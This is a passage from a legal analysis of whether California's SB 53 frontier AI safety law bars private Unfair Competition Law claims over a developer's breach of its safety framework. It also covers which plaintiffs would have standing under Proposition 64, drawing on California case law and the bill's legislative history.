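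Under section 308 of the Penal Code, anyone who made such sales faced either a misdemeanor prosecution or a civil suit by a city attorney, county counsel or district attorney, but the section did not provide for private suits. A second law, the STAKE Act of 1994, required the state's Department of Health Services to run an enforcement program, including sting inspections of shops. Lucky argued that the two laws formed a complete and exclusive enforcement system. The trial court dismissed the suit, but the Court of Appeal reversed, and the Supreme Court agreed 6–1 that the suit could proceed.

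Lucky first argued that nobody could use the UCL to sue over a statute that gave them no right to sue. The court replied that the UCL itself supplies the right, as it had held in 1983. The legislature had left that holding in place when it amended the UCL in 1992. The 1983 decision is also why the shoppers in the salmon case could later base a UCL claim on another statute without controversy.

The court also rejected Lucky's argument about an exclusive system, which it said amounted to a claim that the tobacco laws had silently repealed part of the UCL. California courts strongly presume against silent repeals and accept one only if the two laws cannot operate together. The tobacco laws and the UCL could, because a private suit took no powers away from prosecutors or the health department, and the Attorney General could join one to seek civil penalties that a private plaintiff cannot get.

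Section 17205 supported the same result. The court took "expressly" to mean in direct or unmistakable terms, and neither tobacco law limited UCL remedies in such terms. To rule for Lucky, the court would have had to delete "expressly" or replace it with "implicitly".

In a footnote, the court observed that section 308 made sellers subject to suits by the officials it listed, but did not state that they were subject *only* to such suits. The decision is therefore less helpful to a plaintiff when the legislature has used the word "only", as it did in SB 53's penalty clause. The court also left undecided whether the legislature could ever limit UCL standing by implication, so a defendant with better evidence than Lucky's could still try to prove an implied bar.

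The Attorney General filed a brief in the case warning of "vigilante justice", while the California District Attorneys Association argued that private plaintiffs could supplement public enforcement.

Justice Brown, the lone dissenter, thought the suit showed everything wrong with the UCL. The plaintiff's only shareholder was its lawyer's mother, who had bought $1,000 of stock, and the lawyer had filed eight nearly identical suits against almost 2,000 defendants. Brown read the UCL as allowing private persons to bring complaints to a prosecutor, not to court. She also argued that deciding when not to sue over violations of the tobacco laws is part of a prosecutor's job. An elected official can weigh whether a case is worth bringing and answers to voters for the choice, whereas a private plaintiff may mainly want attorneys' fees.

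Justice Baxter reluctantly joined the majority. He was concerned that a retailer would be less willing to settle with the government if it might still face private suits over the same sales. He noted that injunctions are discretionary, so the trial judge could still refuse one if the suit interfered with public enforcement.

Stop Youth Addiction's suit would fail today because it had not lost anything itself. In 2004, California's voters passed Proposition 64, which limited who can sue under the UCL by adding the injury and loss requirements. Those requirements answer much of Brown's objection, because the dissent accepted that suits by people with a real injury of their own raised no significant constitutional concern. But Proposition 64 did not change which statutes a plaintiff can borrow, and the Supreme Court has continued to rely on the Stop Youth Addiction decision for its rule on borrowing.

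### A right to sue that Congress repealed

In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that even the repeal of a statute's private right to sue did not block a UCL claim. Repealing such a right seems to be a more deliberate choice than never granting one, and the legislature had never granted one under the tobacco laws.

The federal Truth in Savings Act regulates what banks must disclose to customers about their accounts. It originally let customers sue for damages, but in 1996 Congress repealed that provision, effective September 30, 2001. After that date, plaintiffs filed a class action against Bank of America under the UCL, borrowing alleged violations of the act. They sought restitution and an injunction. The lower courts ruled for the bank, reasoning that the repeal showed Congress wanted no private enforcement.

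The Supreme Court looked instead to the act's savings clause, which Congress had kept and which preserved state laws on account disclosures as long as they were consistent with the act. A UCL claim that borrows the federal requirements holds a bank to the same standard, so the court counted the UCL among those state laws. The bank conceded that California could have copied the act into its own code and added a private right of action. The court saw no reason to treat the UCL differently when it achieved a similar result.

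The bank also pointed to a failed 2001 proposal to restore private suits under the federal act. The court replied that the proposal's failure was no evidence of Congress's view of state-law claims.

Another part of the court's reasoning applies well beyond banking. The court explained that a UCL plaintiff uses the borrowed statute to define what is unlawful and then seeks the UCL's own remedies, rather than "enforcing" the borrowed statute. A bank must defend its disclosures in court either way, but the remedies differed substantially. The repealed provision had offered actual damages, an additional $100 to $1,000 in individual suits, and attorneys' fees, while the UCL offered private plaintiffs only restitution and an injunction. The court did not decide whether the outcome would have been different if the UCL had allowed damages.

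The federal government told the U.S. Supreme Court that the decision was correct and did not need review, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's case summary of *Bank of America, N.A. v. Rose*.

*Rose* is still not a complete victory for plaintiffs. The court accepted, as a general proposition, the bank's argument that plaintiffs may not use the UCL to get around a legislative decision to rule out private enforcement. The law firm Seyfarth concluded that the court had answered the broad question in defendants' favor and let the plaintiffs win on an exception. That is a fair reading of how the court treated the savings clause, but it gives too little weight to section 17205, which the court also cited and which applies whether or not a statute has a savings clause.

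### The insurance exception

On the day it decided *Rose*, the court also confirmed that plaintiffs cannot borrow the Unfair Insurance Practices Act, which prohibits misconduct such as failing to settle claims in good faith. In 1979, the court had held in *Royal Globe*, by a single vote, that injured people could sue insurers under the act. The plaintiff in that case had fallen in a supermarket and accused the store's insurer of not settling promptly.

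The court overruled *Royal Globe* in *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund* (1988). It found signs in the legislative history that lawmakers had expected only the state's Insurance Commissioner to enforce the act. It also worried that *Royal Globe* had encouraged more lawsuits and raised insurance costs. After *Moradi-Shalal*, nobody could sue under the act's list of unfair claims practices, but policyholders could still sue their insurers for fraud, breach of contract or bad faith.

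Plaintiffs then sued under the UCL. Under the ordinary borrowing rule, their lack of a right to sue under the insurance act should not have barred these claims. The Courts of Appeal still rejected a series of them, and later disagreed about how far the ban on such claims extended.

The California Supreme Court settled that disagreement in *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013). Yanting Zhang had a dispute with an insurer over fire damage to a commercial property, and alleged that the company had advertised timely coverage while never intending to pay the true value of claims. The court let the UCL claim proceed because false advertising and bad faith are unlawful independently of the insurance act, even if the same conduct might also violate the act.

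But the majority added that a plaintiff cannot base a UCL claim on the act's prohibitions alone. It treated *Moradi-Shalal* as proof that the legislature had considered private suits and decided against them, and so placed the act under the looser sentence from *Cel-Tech*.

Justice Werdegar, who had written the opinion in *Stop Youth Addiction*, agreed that Zhang should win but, joined by Justice Liu, objected to this part. Werdegar argued that *Moradi-Shalal* had held that the legislature did not create a right to sue, not that it meant to forbid suits under other laws. She also considered the majority's statement unnecessary, since Zhang had not tried to borrow the act. The majority replied that the court had already made this distinction in 1995, when it let an insurance agency base a UCL claim on violations of California's antitrust law but not on violations of the insurance act.

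Werdegar's position fits section 17205 better. The majority identified nothing in the insurance act that expressly excludes UCL claims, and the tobacco laws also left enforcement to public officials. The best explanation for the different results is that the court believed it had evidence of what the legislature had decided about insurance, while Lucky could only point to other enforcers. Defendants can therefore argue that a UCL claim is blocked whenever a statute's history suggests that lawmakers wanted only a regulator to enforce it. Five justices signed the majority's statement, so a lower court would be unlikely to disregard it even if it wasn't necessary to the decision.

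### Claims that skip a required step

Some statutes allow private suits only under certain conditions. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A private plaintiff may sue over a missing warning, but must first send a notice to the business and to public prosecutors and wait 60 days. In a suit by Consumer Defense Group, the California Court of Appeal explained that the notice must give both recipients a chance to investigate and correct the problem before anyone sues.

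The plaintiffs in *In Re Vaccine Cases* (2005) alleged that vaccine makers had failed to give Proposition 65 warnings, and they based a UCL claim on the same allegation. Three of the manufacturers had never received a proper notice, so the plaintiffs could not sue them under Proposition 65. The California Court of Appeal held that the UCL claim against those three failed as well. It also rejected the UCL claim against the other manufacturers because they had not violated Proposition 65, so there was no violation for the UCL claim to borrow.

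The court's explanation for the first three is somewhat awkward. It reasoned that without the notice there was no statutory violation to borrow, but a company can fail to warn people whether or not anyone has sent it one. The same problem came up in the California Court of Appeal's *Consumer Advocacy Group, Inc. v. Kintetsu Enterprises of America*, where a group had sent hotels and shops notices too broad to identify the alleged violations. The court refused to let the group bring a UCL claim on the same allegations without valid notices. Otherwise, any plaintiff could have avoided the notice requirement by citing a different statute in the complaint.

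The California Supreme Court went further in *Loeffler v. Target Corporation* (2014). In California, stores owe sales tax to the state and may charge their customers a matching amount. Customers alleged that Target had charged this amount on hot coffee to go, which they believed was exempt from the tax. They sued under the UCL and another consumer statute for refunds and an order to stop the charges.

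To decide whether Target had overcharged anyone, a court would first have to decide whether the coffee was taxable. The tax code assigned that decision to the State Board of Equalization, subject to court review through the code's own procedures. The code also contained a safe harbor for a store that passes the disputed charges on to the Board. The Supreme Court concluded that the tax code provided the only way to resolve the dispute and that the customers' suit was inconsistent with the code.

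The justices split four to three, with Justice Liu dissenting, according to The UCL Practitioner's *Interplay between UCL and tax code* (2019). The Court of Appeal had relied heavily on a provision of the state constitution that limits suits for tax refunds. The Supreme Court based its decision on the tax code instead, which makes the decision easier for businesses in other fields to cite. When summarizing its reasons, the court cited the Board's role and the store's safe harbor, not a clause excluding the UCL.

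Seyfarth noted that, under a 1974 decision, the customers could still ask a court to order the store to seek a refund from the Board.

Still, a UCL claim can survive *Loeffler* when an agency has a role. The health department inspected shops for illegal tobacco sales, but a court could decide without its help whether a shop had sold cigarettes to a child. In *Loeffler*, the Board had the job of deciding, before any court did, whether a sale was taxable, and a UCL suit would have taken that decision away from it.

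### Bars written into the statute

The legislature can avoid these arguments by writing the limit into the statute. The following four laws do so in different ways.

| Law | Key words | Effect on UCL claims |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act, Civil Code section 1798.150(c) | Nothing in the act may serve as "the basis for a private right of action under any other law" | Consumers can sue under the act over certain data breaches, but private plaintiffs cannot borrow its other duties |
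| Supply-chain transparency law, Civil Code section 1714.43 | The "exclusive remedy" is a suit by the Attorney General for an injunction | Private plaintiffs cannot borrow the duty to disclose |
| Item Pricing Act, Civil Code section 7104 | The act's own remedies are "the exclusive remedies" for individuals, government agencies and the police alike | Shoppers and public officials can use only the act's own remedies |
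| Penal Code section 186.11, on patterns of fraud and embezzlement | Nobody may bring "two separate actions" over the same acts, one under this section and one under the UCL | The UCL remains available, but not in addition to this section |

The court in *Stop Youth Addiction* cited the item-pricing and fraud laws as evidence that the legislature knows how to limit UCL remedies when it wants to. Of the four laws, only the fraud law refers to the UCL specifically. A bar can therefore be express without naming the UCL, as long as its words plainly cover UCL claims.

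The privacy act has the most thorough wording because it addresses borrowing directly. Its clause covers private suits under "any other law", so a plaintiff cannot avoid it by suing under the UCL.

The supply-chain law requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. It makes an action by the Attorney General the exclusive remedy for a violation, but a savings clause preserves remedies for violations of other laws. That clause is more naturally read to protect claims with an independent basis, such as a claim that a company lied about its suppliers, than to let a plaintiff count the UCL as one of those other laws and a missing disclosure as a violation of it. The second reading would let anyone with standing sue over a missing disclosure, so the Attorney General's remedy would no longer be exclusive.

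### Which details matter

To see how the cases that allowed borrowing differ from those that did not, suppose a California law requires gyms to refund canceled memberships within 30 days and lets city attorneys sue violators for a $500 fine. A gym keeps $60 that it owes a former member, who sues under the UCL to get it back.

If the law contains nothing else relevant, the member can probably borrow it for a UCL claim. The gym would have to argue that naming city attorneys excludes everyone else. Lucky made roughly the same argument without success. But if the legislature adds a sentence making the fine the exclusive remedy, the member's claim fails, because that sentence meets the tests in both *Cel-Tech* and section 17205.

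The legislative history could make the case much closer. If committee reports show that lawmakers considered and rejected letting members sue, the gym would compare the law to the insurance act. The member would answer, as Werdegar did, that declining to create a new right to sue does not take away an existing one. A savings clause in the gym law would strengthen that answer. Without one, the result might depend on whether the reports show that lawmakers meant to bar all private suits or only declined to add another kind.

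A statute's procedural requirements can also block a UCL claim. If the law requires members to give a gym written notice before suing, a member who skips the notice cannot use the UCL to avoid that requirement. If a state agency must first determine whether a refund is due, the gym can cite *Loeffler* to argue that the UCL claim is blocked. That argument would be much weaker if the agency only investigated complaints and issued fines.

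Even if the statute blocks a UCL claim based on its violation, the member can base the claim on false advertising, as Zhang did, if the gym advertised fast refunds that it never intended to pay. Seeking only the $60 also helps, because in both *Rose* and *Zhang* the court was more comfortable with private UCL suits since they could not produce damages. The UCL would not let the member, as a private plaintiff, collect the $500 fine.

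The outcome is hardest to predict if the law lets *only* a city attorney sue for the fine. Read literally, that restriction does not cover the member's suit, because the member is not asking for the fine. The gym would respond that the legislature wanted one official to decide which violations were worth pursuing, and that a private suit over the same late refund defeats that purpose.

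## Does SB 53 bar a borrowed claim?

SB 53 resembles the hardest version of the gym law, in which only a city attorney can sue for the fine. It names one enforcer and uses the word "only", but it never mentions the UCL or calls any remedy exclusive. If it still bars borrowed claims, the subscriber, the hacked company and the watchdog group in the earlier hypothetical would lose their claims, however clear the breach or large their losses.

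Under *Cel-Tech*, a developer would have to show that SB 53 either clearly permits the conduct or bars the suit. It cannot show that SB 53 permits a framework breach, because section 22757.12 requires developers to comply with their frameworks and section 22757.15 penalizes noncompliance. SB 53 does permit some narrower conduct, such as putting the information required in a transparency report in a system card instead, so a plaintiff could not use the UCL to demand a separate report. No similar provision protects a developer that breaks its own framework, so the dispute is about whether the legislature barred the suit.

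### What the word "only" restricts

The disputed clause in SB 53 allows only the Attorney General to sue to recover "a civil penalty described in this section." Read literally, it reserves only that remedy. A private UCL plaintiff would seek restitution or an injunction instead.

Two law firms' summaries of the clause point to opposite results. McGuireWoods (2025) wrote that the section allows "enforcement actions by the attorney general only", which seems to rule out suits by anyone else. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) described a narrower rule, that only the Attorney General can recover the civil penalty, and this is closer to the text. McGuireWoods was condensing the section into a couple of lines and may not have had the UCL in mind, but a developer trying to block a UCL claim would need a court to adopt a reading like McGuireWoods's.

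Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, and on the narrow reading "only" keeps district attorneys and city attorneys from seeking SB 53's penalties. This answers the developer's best textual argument, which is that the narrow reading makes "only" pointless because SB 53 gives private persons no right to sue over a framework breach, so they could not have collected the penalties anyway. District attorneys and city attorneys could sue over cigarette sales to children under the tobacco law, but the legislature may have wanted one statewide official to handle million-dollar penalties against AI companies.

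Section 22757.15 also provides no remedy except money. If the penalty were the only remedy for a framework breach, no court could order a developer to run a safety test it had promised and skipped, even at the Attorney General's request. A developer could avoid that odd result by arguing that the Attorney General may still seek an injunction under the UCL, while private plaintiffs may not. But that argument would require "only" to cover every kind of legal action over SB 53's duties, when the sentence it appears in is about one penalty.

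SB 53 has no express bar like those in the California Consumer Privacy Act and the supply-chain law, but it does expressly preempt local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This was one of several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11. The opponents did not obtain a limit on the UCL.

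### The savings clause

Under the savings clause in section 5 of SB 53, the bill's duties add to those in other laws, do not relieve anyone of other duties, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

Section 5 is uncodified, meaning the bill did not add it to any code, so a reader of the Business and Professions Code could easily miss this clause. It is still law, because the Legislature passed it and the governor signed it with the rest of the bill. It also states a rule about the act's effect, so a court has more reason to consider it than to consider the general findings at the start of the bill.

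The savings clause that helped the plaintiffs in *Rose* preserved state laws on bank disclosures. SB 53's clause mentions "remedies," which makes it more useful to a plaintiff seeking the UCL's remedies.

A developer could reply that the clause protects only rights and remedies that already existed. Before 2026, breaking a safety framework did not violate SB 53, so nobody could have borrowed such a violation. On this view, a borrowed claim is a new right that the clause does not preserve. The plaintiff would answer that the UCL remedy already existed, even if the violation is new, because the UCL's coverage grows whenever the legislature makes something else unlawful.

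The developer could also point out that the savings clause refers to the act's "duties and obligations". The sentence on the Attorney General is not a duty, so perhaps it can limit other remedies even though the duties cannot. That is a fair reading of the grammar, but it shows only that the savings clause might not cancel a bar found elsewhere in the act, and the developer would still have to find one.

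AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the vetoed bill, contains almost the same clause. SB 1047 would have put it in the Business and Professions Code and applied it to "this chapter". SB 53 applies it to "this act", probably because SB 53 added provisions to three different codes. The reuse makes the clause look like boilerplate and is not evidence that anyone was thinking about the UCL.

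The savings clause still supports the plaintiff. It probably could not preserve a borrowed claim if SB 53 also had an exclusive-remedy clause, but SB 53 has none. Even without the savings clause, the plaintiff could rely on section 17205.

### The case for a bar

The developer's case improves if a court looks beyond the penalty clause to the design of the whole act.

SB 53 lets only certain safety staff sue over retaliation, and the legislature removed contractors from that group late in the process. A developer would argue that lawmakers this careful about who could sue did not mean to let any customer with a financial loss sue over the framework itself. The whistleblower section also makes its remedies cumulative with those under all other California laws, while section 22757.15 has no such provision.

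The plaintiff would answer that employees needed a new right because the legislature had newly prohibited retaliation for disclosures about catastrophic risk or violations of the act, and that granting this right did not stop anyone else from using the UCL. Justice Werdegar made the same distinction in *Zhang*, although the majority there was more willing to find a bar. The savings clause is similar to the missing sentence and applies to the whole act.

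SB 53 gives members of the public the limited role of reporting critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports and may review the public's. A developer could argue that the legislature wanted outsiders to alert the state and let officials decide what to do. That argument is close to Justice Brown's view of the UCL in *Stop Youth Addiction*, which the majority rejected.

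Confidentiality gives the developer a stronger argument. The office must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before sending an incident report even to the governor. The legislature found that releasing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A private suit over a missing incident report would let the plaintiff's lawyers demand much of the same information from the developer.

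That argument is much weaker against a claim that a developer breached its framework. The framework is public, and the duty to follow it does not depend on any confidential filing. Evidence of a breach may be sensitive, but courts routinely limit who can see documents in a lawsuit. A judge could therefore bar private claims that borrow the confidential reporting duties but allow claims that borrow the duty to follow the framework.

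The developer could also point out that SB 53's penalty depends on the violation's severity. Failing to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is far more serious than publishing a document late, and the Attorney General can decide which breaches deserve a lawsuit. A private plaintiff might sue over a trivial breach because many customers paid for the product. But the severity rule governs only SB 53's penalty. A judge hearing a UCL claim can refuse an injunction over a trivial breach, and a plaintiff who lost nothing cannot sue.

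SB 53 also lacks the features that blocked UCL claims over sales tax and chemical warnings. No agency has the job of deciding, before a court does, whether a developer followed its framework. The Attorney General must prove a breach in court. The act also doesn't require anyone to send a notice and wait before suing, so a UCL plaintiff would not be avoiding such a requirement.

### How the enforcement provisions changed

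A developer might have a stronger argument in the bill's history. Courts bar UCL claims based on the insurance act partly because of what lawmakers seem to have intended, and lawmakers cut back SB 53's enforcement provisions considerably before passing it.

SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General a long list of remedies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis for a July 16 hearing, shows that SB 53 started with a shorter list.

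| Version | Who could sue for penalties | Remedies for a developer's safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The Attorney General, without the word "only" | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat, if the violation caused certain harms or an imminent threat to public safety; also injunctions, damages, punitive damages and attorneys' fees |
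| SB 53, draft of July 8, 2025 | Only the Attorney General | A civil penalty, with the amounts left blank |
| SB 53, amendments agreed in July | Only the Attorney General | Up to $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, depending on knowledge and danger; up to $10 million for repeated knowing violations that created a serious risk |
| SB 53 as enacted | Only the Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity |

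Besides changing penalties, the September amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also moved developers' assessments of internal use from public websites to confidential filings. The Assembly committee described the result as a "very light-touch approach" and its enforcement as "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the law's weakening to tech industry lobbying and wrote that it traded away liability provisions.

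A developer can build its strongest case on this point. The legislature struck a bargain in which companies accepted public commitments and a modest penalty from a single enforcer. If thousands of customers could sue over the same commitments, the companies would face a much worse deal than the one lawmakers approved. *Cel-Tech* warns courts not to use the UCL to override such legislative decisions.

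The details help the developer less than the overall trend does. SB 1047 authorized the Attorney General to seek its damages and other remedies, so removing them reduced what the state could recover. Neither SB 1047's enforcement section nor the July drafts of SB 53 let customers sue over safety violations, so lawmakers had no such right to trade away in September. A borrowed claim would not restore damages, because private plaintiffs cannot get them under the UCL, but it could restore the possibility of an injunction, which SB 1047 expressly offered.

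The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million applied only to repeated knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum for a first such violation was already $1 million, and the cap for minor violations went up. The July version capped the penalty at $10,000 for a developer that unknowingly published a document late and endangered nobody, and waived it for a first violation corrected within 30 days of notice. The enacted law has a cap of $1 million and no such grace period, although a court should set a low penalty for a minor lapse.

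The loss of the grace period helps plaintiffs. If it had survived, a developer could have compared a private UCL suit to the failed Proposition 65 claims, because the suit would have bypassed the developer's chance to fix the problem. In September, business groups asked for a longer period of at least 60 days but did not get it.

Lawmakers also strengthened the duty that matters most here, a developer's duty to follow its own safety framework. The July text required a developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework, then called a safety protocol. By September, the bill also required the developer to "comply with" it and listed noncompliance as a separate ground for a penalty. The word "implement" may already have required compliance, but the final text does so explicitly.

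The word "only" was already in the July 8 draft, when the penalty amounts were still blank, so it was not part of the September bargain. The savings clause was also in the bill by July, and both stayed in when the bill was cut. Read together, they most naturally mean that only the Attorney General collects SB 53's penalties, while remedies under other laws remain available.

A developer could cite two more passages of SB 1047 and argue that lawmakers dropped their references to other laws to stop those laws from applying. First, SB 1047's enforcement section stated that it did "not limit the application of other laws", and SB 53's enforcement section has no such statement. Second, SB 1047 prohibited certain false statements about safety protocols if they violated the part of the Business and Professions Code that includes the UCL, or any other state law. SB 53 replaced that provision with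 its own ban on false statements. But SB 53's savings clause has much the same effect as the first passage, and the reference to the code in the second helped define which statements were forbidden and did not address who could sue.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 does not help developers much either. In the passages that the committee quoted, he objected to the bill's choice of which models to cover, and wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". Those passages are hard to read as a call for less enforcement, although he did not endorse private suits in them.

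### What lawmakers wrote about private suits

The committee's own discussions in July and September do not mention the UCL. They describe enforcement by the Attorney General but do not address whether anyone else could sue over a framework breach. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated September 12, does not mention the UCL either.

The letters reprinted in these analyses do not mention the possibility of customers suing under another law either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and asked the state to concentrate on material failures. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that vague definitions might expose companies to liability. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that developers would have to be accountable for their commitments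 "or face monetary penalties".

A developer could cite the Senate analysis's cost estimates as weak evidence that SB 53 bars a borrowed claim. The California Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight positions, and the analysis predicted costs to the courts from "enforcement actions and whistleblower cases". It did not predict many consumer suits. But "enforcement actions" is imprecise, and the analysis was not carefully updated, since it reprinted a statement from Wiener's office that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope, a power that the latest amendments had removed.

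This silence helps plaintiffs more than developers. In *Moradi-Shalal*, the court found signs that lawmakers expected only the Insurance Commissioner to enforce the insurance act. The analyses of SB 53 contain no comparable discussion of whether private suits should be possible. Under section 17205, the legislature did not need to discuss the UCL to leave it in place.

A developer could fairly respond that nobody asked for a bar because everyone assumed the Attorney General would be the only enforcer. It would need better documents to prove that. The Judiciary Committees' analyses are an obvious place to look, since the Assembly Judiciary Committee examined the whistleblower suits in detail. A floor speech would probably help less, because California courts give little weight to one legislator's understanding of a bill.

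### What law firms have written

Published commentary mostly addresses who can enforce SB 53 directly, rather than whether the act bars a borrowed claim. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that whistleblowers can sue but that the act has no private right of action for its other provisions. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* likewise describes a private right of action for whistleblowers and civil penalties enforced by the Attorney General.

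SB 53 has no private right of action, but that doesn't settle whether a plaintiff can borrow it for a UCL claim. The tobacco laws in *Stop Youth Addiction* had no private right of action either, and the California Supreme Court still allowed the UCL claim. A company that treats this as a ban on all private lawsuits is assuming that SB 53 bars UCL claims, which is the question in dispute.

Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden came closer to this question in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. They wrote that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI, and warned in a footnote that a developer's compliance with the duty to publish a framework may still be subject to general California laws, such as the False Advertising Law. They evidently did not think SB 53 had displaced those laws. But a false-advertising claim requires a misleading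 statement, while a borrowed claim could succeed even if the developer had misled nobody.

None of these firms took a position on borrowing, and legal scholars appear not to have published on it. The firms wrote short guides to help companies comply with a new law, so a court would have little reason to treat them as authority for either side.

### Which reading is stronger

The better reading is that SB 53 does not bar a UCL claim based on a framework breach. The word "only" applies to a penalty that a private plaintiff would not seek. Section 17205 requires any limit on the UCL's remedies to be express. The developer's other arguments all depend on an implied limit, which the savings clause makes harder to infer.

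There seems to be about a one in three chance that a court would find that SB 53 bars a borrowed claim. The chance is not lower because the insurance cases show that the California Supreme Court will sometimes enforce a limit that the legislature never wrote down. SB 53 gives a court more reason to do so than the tobacco laws did, because it has the word "only", a detailed system of confidential reporting and a recent history of compromise. A judge worried about large class actions over technical breaches could use these features to distinguish *Stop Youth Addiction*. Federal judges might be especially cautious about allowing a new kind of claim, since they would have to predict what the California Supreme Court would do.

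New evidence could change the estimate. A committee report showing that lawmakers considered UCL suits and meant to prevent them would make SB 53 look much more like the insurance act. The Attorney General's view might also carry some weight, although that office's warnings about private enforcement did not persuade the court in the tobacco case.

### Wording that would settle it

The legislature could bar private claims by adding one sentence, modeled on the Consumer Privacy Act, providing that nothing in SB 53 may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. That would stop customers from borrowing SB 53 but would not affect suits by public officials. Making the penalty the "exclusive remedy" would be riskier, because it could also prevent the Attorney General from using the UCL to stop a continuing breach. In either case, the legislature should amend the savings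 clause to match.

A smaller change might not be enough. If the legislature rewrote the penalty clause so that only the Attorney General could "enforce" SB 53, developers would have a better argument than they have now. But a plaintiff could still argue that the clause did not apply, because *Rose* held that a UCL plaintiff is not enforcing the borrowed statute.

To allow private claims, the legislature could declare that a violation of SB 53 is an unlawful business practice under section 17200. It could instead copy the sentence from the whistleblower section into section 22757.15, making the penalty cumulative with remedies under all other California laws. Either change would remove the developer's argument that SB 53 bars these claims.

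## Who has lost the money or property that a private suit requires?

Even if SB 53 does not bar a borrowed claim, a private plaintiff needs standing to sue under the UCL. Section 17204 of the Business and Professions Code requires the plaintiff to have suffered an "injury in fact" and lost money or property as a result of the developer's breach.

The requirement dates from Proposition 64, a 2004 ballot measure. In *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.*, Justice Evans (2023) recounted the argument for the measure, which was that lawyers with no client or evidence of harm were filing frivolous suits against small businesses.

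This requirement is a problem for private plaintiffs suing over SB 53, because the act is meant to prevent disasters. A developer that skips a safety test may put thousands of people at slightly greater risk without causing any of them to lose money. Someone frightened by the untested model has a reasonable complaint but can't sue on that basis alone, because fear is not a loss of money or property.

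### What counts as a loss

"Injury in fact" comes from federal constitutional law. The injury must be concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. The UCL is stricter than federal law in that only economic injuries count.

The loss can be very small, though. The California Supreme Court's main decision on the subject, *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), asks only for an "identifiable trifle" of economic injury, and the plaintiff does not need to put an exact figure on it to have standing. The court gave four examples of how a plaintiff might lose money or property:

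- paying more, or receiving less, than they otherwise would have in a transaction;
- seeing the value of their property interest reduced;
- being deprived of money or property to which they have a legally recognizable claim;
- having to make a transaction that would otherwise have been unnecessary.

The list is not exhaustive. An AI subscriber would probably rely on the first example, and a company that had to repair its computers after an attack could use the second or the fourth.

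In *Kwikset*, a manufacturer labeled its door locks "Made in U.S.A.", although some contained foreign parts, and buyers who had believed the label sued. The company argued that the buyers had lost nothing because the locks worked. The court disagreed because the buyers had paid for locks they would not have bought, at least at that price, if the labels had been accurate.

The court recognized that buyers can care about how a product was made even when they cannot detect any difference when using it. Its examples included kosher and halal food, and diamonds that did not finance a war. A subscriber could argue that safety testing is similar. Two chatbots might give equally good answers, but some customers would pay more for the one whose maker had checked whether it could help someone build a weapon.

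In *Clayworth v. Pfizer* (2010), decided a year earlier, pharmacies had accused drug manufacturers of fixing prices. The manufacturers pointed out that the pharmacies had passed the overcharges on to their own customers. The court held that the pharmacies still had standing because they had lost money when they paid the inflated prices, regardless of how much they recovered later.

*Clayworth* also held that standing does not depend on eligibility for restitution. A plaintiff who has lost money because of a practice can ask for an injunction even if the defendant has nothing to give back. Most people harmed by a framework breach would never have paid the developer, so if standing depended on restitution, only customers and a few others could sue.

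### When the plaintiff must have believed something

The words "as a result of" require a causal connection between the practice and the loss. In a case about a false statement, that connection is reliance, meaning the plaintiff believed the statement and acted on it. Someone who never saw the "Made in U.S.A." label could not have bought a lock because of it.

The California Supreme Court explained the rule in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), a class action by smokers who accused cigarette companies of lying about the dangers of smoking. The people who bring such a case must have relied on the lies, but the lies do not have to be their only reason for the purchase. If they were exposed to a long advertising campaign, they do not have to identify the particular advertisements that persuaded them. The other class members do not have to prove reliance individually to satisfy Proposition 64.

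A plaintiff who borrows SB 53 would sue under the unlawful prong, not the fraudulent prong at issue in *Tobacco II*, but may still have to show reliance. In *Durell v. Sharp Healthcare* (2010), an uninsured patient challenged a hospital's prices under the unlawful prong, alleging that the hospital had broken a consumer law against misrepresentation. The Court of Appeal held that the patient had to plead reliance because the borrowed violation was itself a form of deception. The claim failed because the complaint did not plead it. The California Supreme Court took the same approach in *Kwikset*.

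Whether a plaintiff must plead reliance depends on which SB 53 duty the plaintiff borrows. The ban on materially false or misleading statements is a rule against deception, so *Durell* almost certainly applies, and the plaintiff would have to plead that they read or heard the statement and spent money because of it. The duty to comply with a framework is different, because a company hacked by an untested model suffers the same damage whether or not anyone there has heard of the framework.

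A developer would still argue that every framework claim is about a broken promise, and therefore about deception. That argument fits some plaintiffs better than others, such as a subscriber who claims to have trusted the framework. That subscriber is complaining about being misled, whatever section of SB 53 the complaint cites.

### When the loss would have happened anyway

The California Supreme Court has said much less about causation in cases that don't involve misrepresentation. In *Aetna*, Evans acknowledged that the court's precedents established that some causal connection must exist, but were otherwise of limited use.

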